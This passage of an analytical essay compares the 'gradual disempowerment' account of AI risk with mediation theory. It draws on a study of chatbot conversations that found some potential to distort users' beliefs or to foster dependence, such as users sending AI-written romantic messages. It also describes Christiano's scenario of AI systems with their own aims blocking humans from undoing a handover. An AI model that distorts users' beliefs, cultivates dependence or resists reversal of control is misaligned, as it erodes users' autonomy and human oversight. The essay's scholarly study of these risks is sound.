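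Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to give the user false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. They found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

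About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them as written. The messages came with instructions, such as to wait three or four hours before replying. A few users later regretted sending them and said "it wasn't me".

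In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with more potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

The ratings are less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of people's ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. It counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and the 8% figure depends on the distinction between those two.

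The link to whole institutions is also indirect. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams outperform people working without AI, but their output reflects their members' values less faithfully, more and more of the economy's work could drift away from what anybody wants. One week of conversations can't show whether this is happening.

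### What mediation theorists could accept

Nobody seems to have compared gradual disempowerment with mediation theory directly, though the resemblances are easy to find. Jedlička comes closest, because he draws on historians and sociologists who believe technologies and societies shape each other.

Neither account has an outside invader. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, managers, officials and customers cause the loss themselves, each for understandable reasons, so the misdescription claim barely applies. The claim is still partly right when a writer treats "AI" or "competition" as a single power that nobody can influence.

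Both accounts also trace large effects to everyday use. Verbeek's expectant couples went for a scan to see their baby and then faced a series of decisions they had never chosen to face. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with one awkward message may end up unable to write to her boyfriend without it. Each request was reasonable, and checking the chatbot's answers for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

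Finally, both expect technology to change what people value. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as one of the systems that AI could take over from people, and acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences. A poll showing that people are happy with AI would therefore do little to reassure them or mediation theorists.

### Using a technology and being replaced by it

The two sides only partly agree about everyday use. Mediation theory describes what happens to people who use a technology or live with it, whereas gradual disempowerment is largely about people institutions no longer need. The nurses in Leiden may see their patients differently because of the triage algorithm, and a mediation theorist can explain how. But a nurse the hospital never hires because of the algorithm has no relation with it. Someone who has never touched a chatbot can also lose her influence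 if her employer and her government no longer need people like her.

Critics have long accused postphenomenologists of overlooking social structures and history. Longo and Kudina reply that these critics have too static an idea of mediation, and point to Verbeek's "political postphenomenology", which traces how private experience turns into shared habits and public debate. Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek (2019), in *Technological environmentality*, had already shifted the focus from single devices to technology as the surroundings people live in.

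These extensions would help explain the cultural part of gradual disempowerment, such as how millions of private conversations with chatbots might change what a society finds normal. They are less helpful with the tax example, because nobody experiences a change in the sources of government revenue. People learn about it from statistics, and they would need an economist to explain how it affects a minister's incentives.

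### Small steps that add up

Asking whether people could reverse each step is a good safeguard when an army wants to connect an AI system to its missiles, but a poor one against gradual disempowerment, where nearly every step is reversible. A hospital can rehire a clerk, and a parliament can restore a school budget. But after thousands of such steps, the people who want to go back may no longer have any bargaining power.

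In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people handing over their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thought people would eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone who did anything in the world, by which he mostly meant the AI systems, wouldn't want them to. This brings back part of the takeover argument, since the systems have aims of their own and could block their owners.

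*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates a gradual loss of agency from a route through catastrophe, and requires anyone who calls either one existential to explain how people's options become permanently unavailable. For the catastrophic route, it multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that the catastrophe becomes existential. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance that humanity then never recovers give a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to gradual loss. Someone could think it quite likely that people will lose influence to AI and still think they will probably regain some of it.

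History gives some hope that people could recover lost power, but few of its examples apply to AI. After the Black Death, labourers in parts of western Europe could demand higher wages because landowners were desperate for workers, but AI would take away that kind of advantage. Women in many countries won the vote from parliaments made up entirely of men, which shows that people without formal power can persuade those who have it, though those men could hardly have managed without women.

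Mediation theorists say little about permanence. In Verbeek's history of the car, people keep reinterpreting the technology as it keeps changing their lives. He doesn't discuss what would end that process, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way it could end.

### Deciding what counts as a loss

Suppose that in 2060 AI systems do nearly all the work, draft the laws and make the films, and most people are content. We can call this a loss only by comparing it with something else.

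One problem with judging AI's effect on our values by what people valued before AI is that, if old values were always the standard, every moral change would count as damage. People once condemned anaesthesia, for example, and hardly anyone today would call their change of mind a loss.

Sharma and colleagues prefer a person's authentic values, the deep principles that guide her across situations and that she has to discover for herself. They don't object to all influence. In their view, losing the ability to navigate by the stars is harmless if one has GPS. A mediation theorist would still say that technology has already helped form whatever values she discovers. But mediation theorists have trouble with this too, since Pavanini has shown that they also assume something purely human.

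The problem also affects the measurements. Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in which users had made value judgements that weren't their own. Apart from resentment, the main sign they could look for was regret, and someone whose values have changed along with her judgements has no reason to regret them. Their method is therefore least able to find the effect that most interests mediation theorists.

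Influence is a better standard than values because, whatever has shaped people's wishes, one can ask whether institutions would change if those wishes changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply a similar test to machines when they require a system to track human reasons. If most people wanted human judges back, and would have got them in 2026 but not in 2060, then people have lost influence. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require imagining a humanity untouched by technology.

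However, a society could pass this test only because AI systems had shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that nobody ever wanted anything inconvenient. Its institutions could then safely promise to do whatever people asked. To be free in Verbeek's sense, the people of 2060 would also need to be able to find out how AI systems had shaped their wishes and to change that influence. Judging the worst outcome doesn't require this extra condition, because people who can't feed themselves have lost something by any standard.

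Mediation theorists would also count what people gain. Ritter quotes Verbeek's remark that technologies can be a source of "new forms of social agency". A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, might use a chatbot to fight an eviction. But her landlord can use one too, so helping each person doesn't necessarily give more influence to those who had little.

There is no agreed measure of gradual disempowerment yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice a series of subtle losses until they had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It also repeats a question that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to answer: how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

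Whoever designs such a measure will influence the result. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) argues that risk models in cybersecurity help determine what counts as a threat and who counts as responsible. A government that measured disempowerment only by counting jobs would overlook people who can't write to their partners without a chatbot. If it counted only regrets, it would conclude that the contented people of 2060 had lost nothing.
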